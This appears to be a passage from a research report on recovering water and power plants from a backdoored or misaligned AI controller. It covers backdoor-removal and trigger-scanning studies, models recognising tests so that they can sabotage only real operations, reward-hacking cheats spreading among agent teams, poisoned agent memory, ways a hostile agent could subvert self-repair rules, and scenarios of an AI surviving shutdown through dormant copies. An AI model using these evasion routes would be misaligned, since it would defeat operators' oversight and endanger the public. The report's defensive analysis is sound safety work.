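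Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger then removed most of the remaining original backdoors. The more effective version of this training had the model carry on with the user's task, and it cut the original attack's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. A version that had the model announce and refuse the trigger did so in 14 of 18 runs.

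This is a much better result than in 2024, and the treatment may be the best option for an operator who has to keep a suspect model. But the operator could not confirm that it had worked, because only someone who knew the original triggers, as Huang and colleagues did, could test them afterwards. If their better figure carried over to a real plant, about 1 treated model in 20 would still have a working backdoor. They also found traces of trigger recognition inside a model that no longer acted on the trigger.

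### Searching for an unknown trigger

A scanner that could find the trigger would solve much of this problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned training examples especially well. Prompting such a model with the special markers that frame a chat can make it repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner searches these fragments for phrases that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor too.

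Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms, but its announcement gives no detection rate. The scanner needs the model's files, so an operator who rents a model over the internet can't use it. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. In a pump controller, a trigger would more likely produce commands that depend on the tank level, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

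A separate check suggests that some triggers rarely appear in text a model generates freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This tested only the scanner's starting assumption.

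Operators can also try likely triggers one by one. Suppose a waterworks tests every combination of 365 dates and 500 alarm codes. That makes 182,500 trials, or about two days' work at one second each. If the trigger also depends on which of 1,000 valves is open, the same search takes nearly six years. Simple triggers are worth testing, but an attacker can easily choose a more complicated one.

### What clean tests can establish

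The rule for fault-free hours on a test bench also applies to trials of a model. If the model fails at random, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

Even for accidental errors, that is a weak guarantee. If an AI controller gives 1,000 commands a day, the result is consistent with ten of them being bad every day. Showing that fewer than one command in 100,000 is bad would take about 300,000 error-free trials.

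The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in the plant. Suppose it attempts sabotage with probability p whenever it classifies a situation as real, and it misclassifies a test as real with probability r. Each trial then reveals the problem with probability rp, so 300 clean trials show only that rp is below 1%.

| Share of tests the model takes for real work | Highest sabotage rate consistent with 300 clean tests |
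|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% or less | No limit |

If the model recognises every test, no number of trials will help. The operator also can't measure r, because that would require knowing what the model believes.

Models could already recognise tests to some extent in 2025. Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show that they would use this ability to hide anything.

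Making tests more realistic raises r, but realism is difficult to achieve when testing a controller. If an operator feeds the AI live sensor readings and records its commands without carrying them out, the AI could notice within minutes that starting a pump doesn't change the tank level. A simulator would respond to the commands, but its readings might look too regular. The best compromise may be to replay real sensor noise through a simulator that engineers have checked against the plant.

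Tests should also include whatever the AI will see at work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems containing a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% when they worked in teams and saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Anyone who tested these agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams, even though the agents weren't trying to deceive the tester.

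Investigators can also look for the hidden aim directly. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated graders used in training would reward, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the aim was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

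Most operators would be in the fourth team's position. The experiment therefore supports having the developer or a government laboratory examine a suspect model with full access, instead of relying on the plant's own tests. It is weaker evidence that such an examination could show a model to be uncompromised, because the aim left a trail in the training data only because researchers put it there. An aim that developed by itself might leave much less to find.

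### What a replacement model inherits

Replacing the model removes whatever was in its weights, but not what the old agent wrote down. Many agents save notes and turn them into summaries, rules and reusable procedures called skills, which a new model may follow as readily as the old one did.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes an attack called SkillJack, in which an agent turns poisoned records into a skill. After the defenders deleted the records, 80% of the attacks still worked. The survey also cites a test of 21 configurations of agents that learn skills from their own work. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session, so restarting the agent did not always prevent harm.

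Operators may also blame the wrong part. The survey cites a study in which the effects of poisoned shared memory looked like model misalignment. An operator who made that mistake could replace the model, give the new one the old memory, and conclude that both models were misaligned.

The survey recommends isolating the suspect entries and tracing what came from them before deleting anything. The operator then repairs whatever came from those entries and tests whether the bad influence returns once the agent resumes learning. Some of this works at a small scale. The SafeEvolve system retired unsafe skills, and the agents in its tests never retrieved them again. But the survey found little evidence on repairing everything that came from a bad entry.

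Cleaning a memory completely is difficult because an attacker needs only one descendant of a compromised entry to survive. If an entry has 20 descendants and the recovery team has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.95^20, or 36%. An operator who can do without the agent's accumulated experience should therefore give the replacement an empty memory and add back only records of known origin.

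Other agents may need the same treatment. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Removing the bad example from the shared record would be safer than marking it as rejected, though investigators should keep a copy elsewhere.

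Starting with fresh agents helped more. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. After an incident, an operator should therefore restart every agent that saw the bad behaviour, including those that have not yet copied it.

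Warnings also helped, especially early ones. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat had been accepted into the shared record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A plant could warn its other agents as soon as it disconnects a suspect agent, before they have built on that agent's work.

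All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that the agents could not pass honestly, so they had a reason to copy the cheat. A pump controller might have no similar reason to copy sabotage. The results apply more directly to shortcuts that make an agent's performance look better, such as skipping a slow safety check to meet an energy target.

### Letting the agent clean up after itself

Recovery would be faster if the agent could repair its own damage. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that tries to do this. An AIR rule has three parts: the tool whose use activates it, a plain-language description of what counts as an incident, and instructions for fixing the problem. For a waterworks, a rule might activate whenever the agent starts an inlet pump and check whether the tank level is above 3.5 m. If it is, the agent would have to stop the pump and confirm that the level is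 falling.

After each step, the agent checks whether any active rule describes what just happened. If one does, the agent contains the damage, restores a safe state and abandons the task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that wrote code, handled objects in a simulated home and used a web browser, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agents repaired 134 of 143 incidents in the simulated home and 43 of 47 in the browser. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but it made those tasks take about 40% longer.

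In the coding experiments, repair was possible in only 7 of the 25 categories of incident, and the agents repaired all 122 cases in those categories. The damage in the other 18, such as posting sensitive files online, was permanent, so AIR could at best prevent a repeat.

These are strong results for an agent that makes mistakes and is willing to correct them. Xiao and colleagues did not test an adversarial agent, which would have a great deal of power under this design because the same agent decides whether an incident has happened, carries out the repair and writes the next rule. A hostile agent could report that nothing was wrong, stop the pump while leaving a valve open, or write a rule so narrow that it would never apply again. It could also write a rule that blocked the operator's own repairs.

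The rules could still be useful if something else enforced them. A separate program could read an independent gauge, and the backup controller could stop the pump. This would be fast enough for many physical processes. AIR's slowest average times were about 12 seconds to detect an incident and 26 seconds to respond. In that time, water rising at 0.02 m a minute would rise little more than a centimetre. For a rule as simple as a water-level limit, though, a float switch would be faster and easier to trust than any language model.

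### Repairing, rolling back or substituting

Repairing the model makes most sense when investigators have found the trigger, can edit the weights and have no good alternative. But the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and from backdoors that researchers planted. None of the experiments here tried to remove an aim that a model had developed by itself. Such an aim might have no trigger, in which case investigators couldn't compare prompts with and without one to calculate a direction to delete.

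Rollback is quicker and keeps the prompts and tools that staff already know. It is reasonable if the trouble began just after a model update. The operator can test the older version by giving it the inputs that preceded the bad commands, with its outputs disconnected from the plant. If it produces the same commands, rollback won't help. If it doesn't, the older version may be sound, or it may have the same backdoor with a different trigger.

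Substituting a model of different origin avoids having to date the compromise or find the trigger. In Vaid's experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, so changing models can make a large difference. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An operator should therefore choose a substitute by testing it on the plant's own tasks rather than by who developed it.

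Models from different developers can also share a flaw. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, and so did two open models. Backdoors can spread between models too. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers poisoned material collected by a "teacher" model, and a "student" model trained on the teacher's work learned a backdoor that leaked data. Two products with different names may have learned from the same teacher or started from the same published weights.

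Suppose any model has a 2% chance of being compromised independently, and there is a 10% chance that whatever compromised the original also compromised the substitute. The substitute's chance of being compromised is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or about 12%, six times what the operator would expect from an unrelated model. Reducing the chance of a shared cause to 1% would lower the total to about 3%. Before buying a substitute, an operator should therefore ask which base model, teacher models and specialist training data the two models share.

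When staff suspect a backdoor or hidden aim, a substitute with an empty memory is usually the best of the three options, provided the backup can run the plant while they qualify the substitute. The new model may make more unintentional mistakes at first, so it should receive authority in stages. An operator can shorten the wait by choosing the substitute in advance and testing it every few months on recorded plant data. The original AI controller should have no access to the substitute, its settings or the test results.

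## Official guidance and surveys of readiness

Governments now give advice on most of what a recovery plan needs, but some of that advice is about protecting plants from intruders and the rest is about managing AI. An operator whose AI runs the plant has to combine the two.

Most of the advice for plants is part of CI Fortify, which covers how to keep essential services running through a crisis or conflict. CISA issued guidance under that name in May 2026, and in July the Australian Signals Directorate and international partners added a joint guide to isolating control systems.

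In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance on agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, in May 2026. The newest advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA released on 16 October 2026.

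The US administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the title doesn't refer to machines smarter than people. Johnson (2026) calls it the government's "now-preferred term" in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Even NIST's AI web page, opened in 2017, now has the heading "Super intelligence".

### What the agencies assume is compromised

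CI Fortify tells operators to assume that intruders already have some access to the plant network. Isolation cuts intruders off from whoever directs them from outside, limits how far they can spread, and gives staff a protected place to rebuild. Operators first list the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, then prepare to disconnect it from everything else.

Isolation works differently when the adversary is an AI controller. If the AI runs in a supplier's data centre, disconnecting the plant also removes the AI. If it runs on a computer beside the pumps, isolation prevents it from spreading but leaves it controlling the pumps. An operator could easily include the AI in the smallest set because it runs the pumps every day. The operator should leave it out, which means the plant has to be able to run without it.

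Under the December 2025 principles, operators should understand AI's risks, consider whether a process needs AI, govern its use, and build in human oversight and fail-safe measures. The last principle helps most with recovery, since a fail-safe designed for a model that makes mistakes can also stop a hostile one, as long as the model can't alter the fail-safe. The guidance on agents also covers agents that an attacker has taken over and models that misrepresent their own actions.

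In their ten practices, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA make the strongest assumption about the AI itself. They tell organisations to design their security expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They advise giving agents only the access a task requires, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building a quick way to stop the agents. They also ask organisations to find the places where an agent could leave something behind, especially any route for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored.

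Some of this guidance is hard to apply in a plant. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that staff discard after a task. This would prevent agents from leaving messages for later ones, but a plant cannot discard a pump station after each task. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices particularly concern models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards.

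### When the operator cannot tell the cause

NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The incident doesn't have to involve hacking or harm anyone outside the organisation. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical equipment without authority, so an AI that opened a valve it was forbidden to open would qualify.

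An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take it. According to a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, so the agencies would not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore covers agents that act on their own and excludes hijacking and most tampering.

Anyone studying how often agents exceed their instructions needs to separate those cases from ordinary attacks, which the agencies already cover in other guidance.

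But an operator can apply the definition only after an investigation, and has to deal with the pumps before then. The definition also excludes backdoors, so an investigator would have to rule one out to establish that an action was uninstructed, and current tests can't do that. On a strict reading, nobody could confirm a control incident. The agencies presumably expect a judgement on the balance of evidence. OpenAI could make one after the Hugging Face intrusion because it had transcripts of its agents' reasoning, but a water utility that rents its model may have only a list of commands.

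Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. If so, many cases will stay unresolved, and official counts will be too low. Suppose agents act on their own in 30 incidents, and investigators can rule out an attacker in only ten. A register that accepts only confirmed cases would miss the other 20. Adding a "cause undetermined" category would let the register include them with little extra work.

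In its press release announcing the practices, NSA (2026) defines a control incident more loosely, as one in which agents take significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". This definition covers hijacked agents as well as misaligned ones. NSA also says such incidents can happen at any stage, including deployment, and encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

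NSA's wording makes a better trigger for a water works' plan, except that an operator shouldn't wait for real-world effects, because an AI that has disabled an alarm may not have moved any water yet. The formal definition could be used to classify the incident afterwards. The plan should also cover near-misses, which the three agencies define as occurrences that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the June alarm is a good reason to take them seriously.

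### How long isolation must last

CI Fortify sets a demanding target, that plants can operate for weeks or months while cut off. The joint guide warns that isolated systems miss security updates, that outside specialists can see less of what is happening, and that staff will rely more on removable media such as USB sticks, which may carry malicious code. In a widespread crisis, utilities would also compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair specialists.

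The guide tells operators to set a service target, in megawatts or millions of gallons a day, based on what their most important customers need. It recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan and regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. Staff should also keep checking that the plant is isolated, since a forgotten route or a technician trying to help could reconnect it.

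Full isolation is expensive, so the guide suggests reaching it in steps. Its example is an imaginary electricity company that first blocks remote access for people working from home, then remote access from its own offices. It then cuts the links between its plant and office networks, followed by the less important links to other plants, and finally everything else.

The reasoning behind such a plan is easy to put into numbers. If a step costs C a day and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of an attack that day is above C/L. With made-up costs and a loss of $20 million, the thresholds would be:

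| Step | Cost per day | Take it when the daily chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Block access from home | $1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Cut the links to the office network | $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Isolate the plant completely | $100,000 | 1 in 200 |

The steps suit a threat from abroad that grows over days or weeks, but they are much less suited to a hostile AI controller, which already controls the pumps and can tell from each step that more are coming. If staff suspect the AI, they should first remove its authority over the equipment and then use the gradual plan for the remaining connections.

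Some services can't be isolated because customers reach them over the internet. The guide recommends that their operators be able to rebuild vital systems quickly. A company whose AI administers its servers will usually be in this position, so it depends more on clean copies and a practised restart.

The time needed to replace the AI also affects how long a plant must manage without one. Staff may spend weeks qualifying a substitute model, and they have to get its files into an isolated plant without bringing in anything else. Storing the substitute inside the plant beforehand, on a machine that stays switched off, would be safer.

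### What must be shown before restart

In the seventh of their ten practices, the agencies tell organisations to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. Containment is a sensible thing to verify because engineers can test whether a barrier holds, while nobody can yet prove that a suspect model will behave well. At a water works, engineers would send forbidden commands from the AI's test account and check that the float switch and the pressure limits override them.

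"Strengthen" matters as much as "verify". OpenAI's repaired package server contained its agents for less than two days. Suppose a server has six unknown weaknesses, and agents have a 20% chance of finding each one on any given day. The chance that they find at least one that day is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74%. Fixing one of the six only reduces it to 67%. A team that confirms its repair works has learned very little about the other five weaknesses, so it should also reduce what an agent could reach if it got through.

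According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after staff have told them the risks. The requirement to inform executives may be the more valuable one, because in July OpenAI's incident leaders lacked information that its on-call staff already had. Executives at a utility will also be the most aware of overtime costs, so the plan should require engineers to state in writing what they have tested and what they couldn't test.

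The May guidance on agents recommends a rollback to known-good behaviour. For factories, NIST (2026) has drafted a practice guide on restoring industrial control systems after a cyberattack. It is built around attack scenarios developed with companies and acknowledges that layered defences can't remove every risk. An operator could use a guide like this for rebuilding the system and the October practices for the containment test, but would still have to decide whether the AI should get its authority back.

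### Who must be told

Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Only one concerns recovery, which deserves more, although the practices on preparation also cover drills and clean backups.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. A water utility needs to include incident reporting in its plan, with telephone numbers on paper, because it will have to make the calls while its network is down.

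An operator can report an incident promptly without knowing its cause. US law defines a cybersecurity incident by its effect on information or a computer system, while the new definition of a control incident requires the AI to be the source. The agencies note that one event can be both. If a controller has falsified tank readings, the operator knows the readings are unreliable long before knowing why. The operator can report a cyber incident, mention that an AI had control, and leave the classification for later.

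The practices offer less to an organisation attacked by somebody else's agent. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in that the practices mostly tell developers what to do, though they also ask developers to create channels through which affected outsiders can report an incident. But a victim can use such a channel only if it knows whose agent broke in, and Hugging Face didn't know until OpenAI contacted it about credentials. A single government contact point that could pass a warning to every major developer would help more.

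Victims can prepare some of this themselves. SANS offers a nine-question self-check based on the incident. One question is whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers. Another is whether the organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, rather than just report finding no evidence of tampering. For a water works, proof might mean matching its pump software to a protected copy, not just noticing that the pumps seem normal.

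### Advice and law

Operators can ignore almost all of this guidance without penalty. The binding rules that apply to recovery are mostly older, industry-specific ones written with little thought of AI controllers.

| Measure | Mainly for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CI Fortify and the joint isolation guide | Operators of critical infrastructure | Advice |
| December 2025 principles | Operators using AI in plants | Advice |
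| May 2026 guidance on agents | Organisations using AI agents | Advice |
| Ten US practices | Organisations training or testing agents | Voluntary |
| NERC reliability standards | Companies on the main US power grid | Law |
| Annual operating tests | US nuclear reactor operators | Law |
| NIS2 directive | Essential services in the European Union | Law, through each member state |

NERC's standards require grid companies to have restoration plans and to be able to recover their most important computers. The European directive requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. Neither requires operators to show that the service can run with its AI removed.

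The US government's AI Action Plan calls for adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announces the resulting report and lists further work, including an update to NIST's main incident response guide and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

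A utility that suspects a model it rents is compromised needs the developer's help, because only the developer can examine the weights, and perhaps only the developer has the full logs. Until the government settles each party's responsibilities, a utility can specify the developer's duties in its contract. It could require the developer to preserve evidence, answer calls at night and supply an earlier version of the model within a set number of hours.

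The workshop report covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This scope suits operators better than the October definition because it includes every cause they might face.

### Building it in before dependence sets

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue for acting soon. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the same pattern is recurring with AI, and that the stakes are higher because a failed AI control system could cut off power or water. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course as AI displaces workers, so measures that are affordable now may later be too expensive.

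They also point out a circular dependency on a national scale: utilities are coming to rely on AI, and AI relies on data centres that need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator needed a remote AI to end a blackout, and the blackout had shut down the AI's data centre, neither the grid nor the AI could restart without the other.

The argument about cost can easily be tested on a single piece of equipment. Suppose a hard-wired pump switch that bypasses the AI costs $50,000 to install along with the AI and $200,000 to add later. Ignoring interest, installing the switch now is cheaper on average if the chance that the operator will eventually need to add it is above 25%. The real threshold is lower, because the plant would have no switch in the meantime.

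Hand switches, independent gauges and paper drawings will work whatever AI model a plant uses, so uncertainty about how AI will change is a poor reason to delay them. Detailed rules about testing today's models are better avoided, because they could be out of date within a year. Pendleton and colleagues also argue that the money and momentum behind AI are currently enough to cover the extra cost, though they acknowledge that resistance to regulation in the United States is an obstacle.

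### How ready operators are

Evidence on how many organisations have a plan for a compromised AI, and how many rehearse it, is much weaker than the guidance, and the available judgements are discouraging. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have tested their cyber response plans in exercises and real attacks, but not many have updated them for AI incidents. Robert Saul, who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, made a similar claim in the speaker programme for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026). He said that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their response plans.

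Both see many clients and may well be right, but neither describes a sample or gives a percentage. Both also have a commercial interest. Hengesbaugh, for example, is a lawyer who leads Baker McKenzie's data and cyber practice. Their clients may also differ from a small water utility that has never hired an outside firm.

In November 2026, a trade group for infrastructure operators told chief executives to prioritise their assets and test response and recovery (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). The group presumably thinks too few do so, but its advice doesn't measure how many do.

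All eight utilities in FERC's 2017 review would have said in a survey that they were prepared to restore the grid without their control software, although most had never practised doing so.

The wording of a survey question can greatly change the result. Suppose 80% of operators have an incident plan, half of those rehearsed it in the past year, and a fifth of those that rehearsed it practised running without the AI. A security company could truthfully report that 80% of operators have a plan, although only 8% practised running without the AI in the past year.

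Low response rates add to the uncertainty. If a company surveys 1,000 operators, 200 reply and 140 of those have a plan, the headline figure will be 70%. The true share among the 1,000 could be anything from 14%, if none of the others has a plan, to 94%, if they all do. Operators with good plans may be more willing to reply, while a sponsor that sells security products has a reason to publicise whichever question makes customers look least prepared. Readers can better judge a survey if they know its sponsor, date and exact question, and how many operators were invited and how many replied.

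Regulators could get better figures by asking a random sample of operators when they last held a drill, how long they ran without the AI, and how much service they delivered. Those answers would be harder to exaggerate than a statement of confidence, and inspectors could check some of them against the plant's records.

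## Scenario studies of an AI that works against recovery

No operator in the case reports had to recover from an AI determined to keep its position. Several researchers have therefore studied hypothetical cases in which an AI resists removal or has spread beyond one operator's machines.

Scenario studies are good at finding gaps in a recovery plan. If a researcher describes a way for an AI to survive a shutdown and the operator's plan doesn't address it, the plan is incomplete whether or not an AI ever tries it. Scenario studies can also show that some steps have to come before others. They can't establish how likely a scenario is or whether an untested countermeasure would work. A list of ten ways for recovery to fail is not evidence that recovery usually fails, since the length of the list depends partly on the researcher's imagination.

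### Degrees of losing control

Researchers call these cases "loss of control", but they disagree about how bad an incident has to be to qualify. In a playbook for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort incidents into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. An incident in which an AI controller left one town without water for a week would probably be a deviation. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

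They also placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, so the graph is weak evidence on whether the most severe incidents are also the hardest to stop. At a waterworks, for example, a chlorine overdose is severe but staff can end it within hours, while small false entries in the maintenance records might do little harm but last for years.

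The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a framework by Whittlestone and Hobbs in 2026 that looks at causes instead of outcomes. It treats misalignment, resistance to correction and empowerment as the conditions for losing control. Operators can do most about empowerment because they decide what the AI may access. Nobody yet has a reliable way to remove misalignment or resistance to correction.

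A second 2026 report from the centre, by Shane, Moulange and Whittlestone, examines gaps in how the British government handles the risk. The centre had already warned in 2025, in Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that the government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios. Listing a scenario does not give anyone the authority to act on it, so a British water company should not count on an official order to disconnect its AI.

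### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a fuller framework for what to do once an AI is out of control. It covers only catastrophes, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a response plan for the extremely costly cases. No response would help in the impossible cases, and the only remedy is to change infrastructure beforehand so that regaining control would be costly rather than impossible.

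Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental case, no AI is trying to take control. For example, many AI systems might react to each other faster than people can intervene, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it can no longer switch the AI off. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately undermines human control.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading passes its limit. Disconnecting the systems from each other is often enough to end an accident. An adversary can adapt to a cut-off, so Gruetzemacher recommends escalation instead. Officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified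 that the threat is gone.

Both kinds of response come in three classes:

| Class | What the incident justifies | Against an accident | Against an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Automatic cut-offs and required human approval | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power |
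| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Shutdown of power and production |

A compromised controller that had not spread beyond one waterworks would need only a Class 0 response. Gruetzemacher warns that recovery from such incidents may not be easy, because an agent could release damaging software before staff stop it.

The rule is to move up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) reports that nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The rule only partly fills this gap, because officials would have to estimate both kinds of damage during the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control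 Risk* predicts that control will be lost gradually. If so, there may be no obvious moment when the damage reaches the threshold.

Gruetzemacher mostly keeps automatic breakers out of Class 2 because of false alarms. Suppose a breaker at one plant trips needlessly four times a year, at $20,000 each time. The total of $80,000 a year may be a fair price for protection. If a national breaker tripped needlessly only once in 50 years, but that trip cost $100 billion, the average would be $2 billion a year.

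### Breakers that fail towards disconnection

Gruetzemacher wants a compromised breaker to disconnect the AI by default. Otherwise, an adversary could keep the AI connected just by sabotaging the breaker.

At a waterworks, an engineer could connect the AI to the pumps through a relay that stays closed only while it receives power and a regular "healthy" signal from an independent monitor. If either stops, a spring opens the relay and float switches take over the pumps. The AI must not be able to produce the signal itself, or it could hold the relay closed.

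This design causes more needless disconnections. If the relay depends on 20 parts and each fails on average once in ten years, it will open about twice a year because of failed parts alone. The design also gives an outsider an easy way to remove the AI. Both drawbacks are acceptable if the breaker disconnects only the AI and the backup keeps the water flowing. If the breaker also stopped the pumps, each of these part failures would cause an outage.

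Deciding which response to use is harder. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell an accident from an adversary, and operators will seldom know at the start. They can avoid the choice by combining the two responses. The cut-off should be automatic, as for an accident, but the AI should stay disconnected until someone has investigated and authorised reconnection, as for an adversary. Gruetzemacher comes close to this by recommending that systems restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" after a breaker trips.

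### Lifting containment too early

Gruetzemacher's main claim about recovery is that relaxing containment before neutralising the threat "essentially resets the clock". Containment limits what an AI can do, but the AI may still exist. It may have left dormant copies on unmonitored devices, or it may start again when staff turn the machines back on. An AI that is still running could also try to persuade the people investigating it. After a failed attempt, it may know more about how the defenders respond.

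In a small real example, agents escaped through OpenAI's rebuilt package server again within two days. But "resets the clock" is slightly too strong as a general rule, because defenders can use the containment period to replace credentials, remove unnecessary connections and install better monitors, which can make the second attempt harder.

A simple model shows what haste can cost. Suppose two weeks of containment gives a 50% chance of removing the threat completely, and four weeks gives a 90% chance. If an attempt fails, the incident recurs and the team starts again with the same odds. The average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success:

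| Length of each attempt | Average attempts | Average total containment | Average repeat incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 | 4 weeks | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 1.1 | 4.4 weeks | 0.1 |

The patient team spends only three more days in containment on average and has about one-ninth as many repeat incidents. If the AI learns from each failure, the odds worsen with every attempt, which strengthens the case for patience.

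Operators don't have to leave customers without service during this time. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin once the AI is contained, though it will be harder, and describes replacing one containment measure with a less harmful one. If officials had cut the power to stop an AI, they could disconnect the networks and then restore the power. Similarly, a waterworks can shut everything down for an hour, disconnect the AI, and restart the pumps under manual control. It can then keep the AI disconnected for months without much disruption.

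Gruetzemacher also points out that leaving containment in place indefinitely, or replacing the affected equipment, would remove almost all doubt. Doing either across a country's computer networks would be ruinous, but a utility could afford to retire one AI controller permanently.

### Living with a threat that might return

Stix and colleagues go further and argue that society may have to contain the threat forever. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. Since nobody can permanently rule out either trigger, they conclude that society should expect a loss-of-control threat eventually and try to keep it in "perennial suspension".

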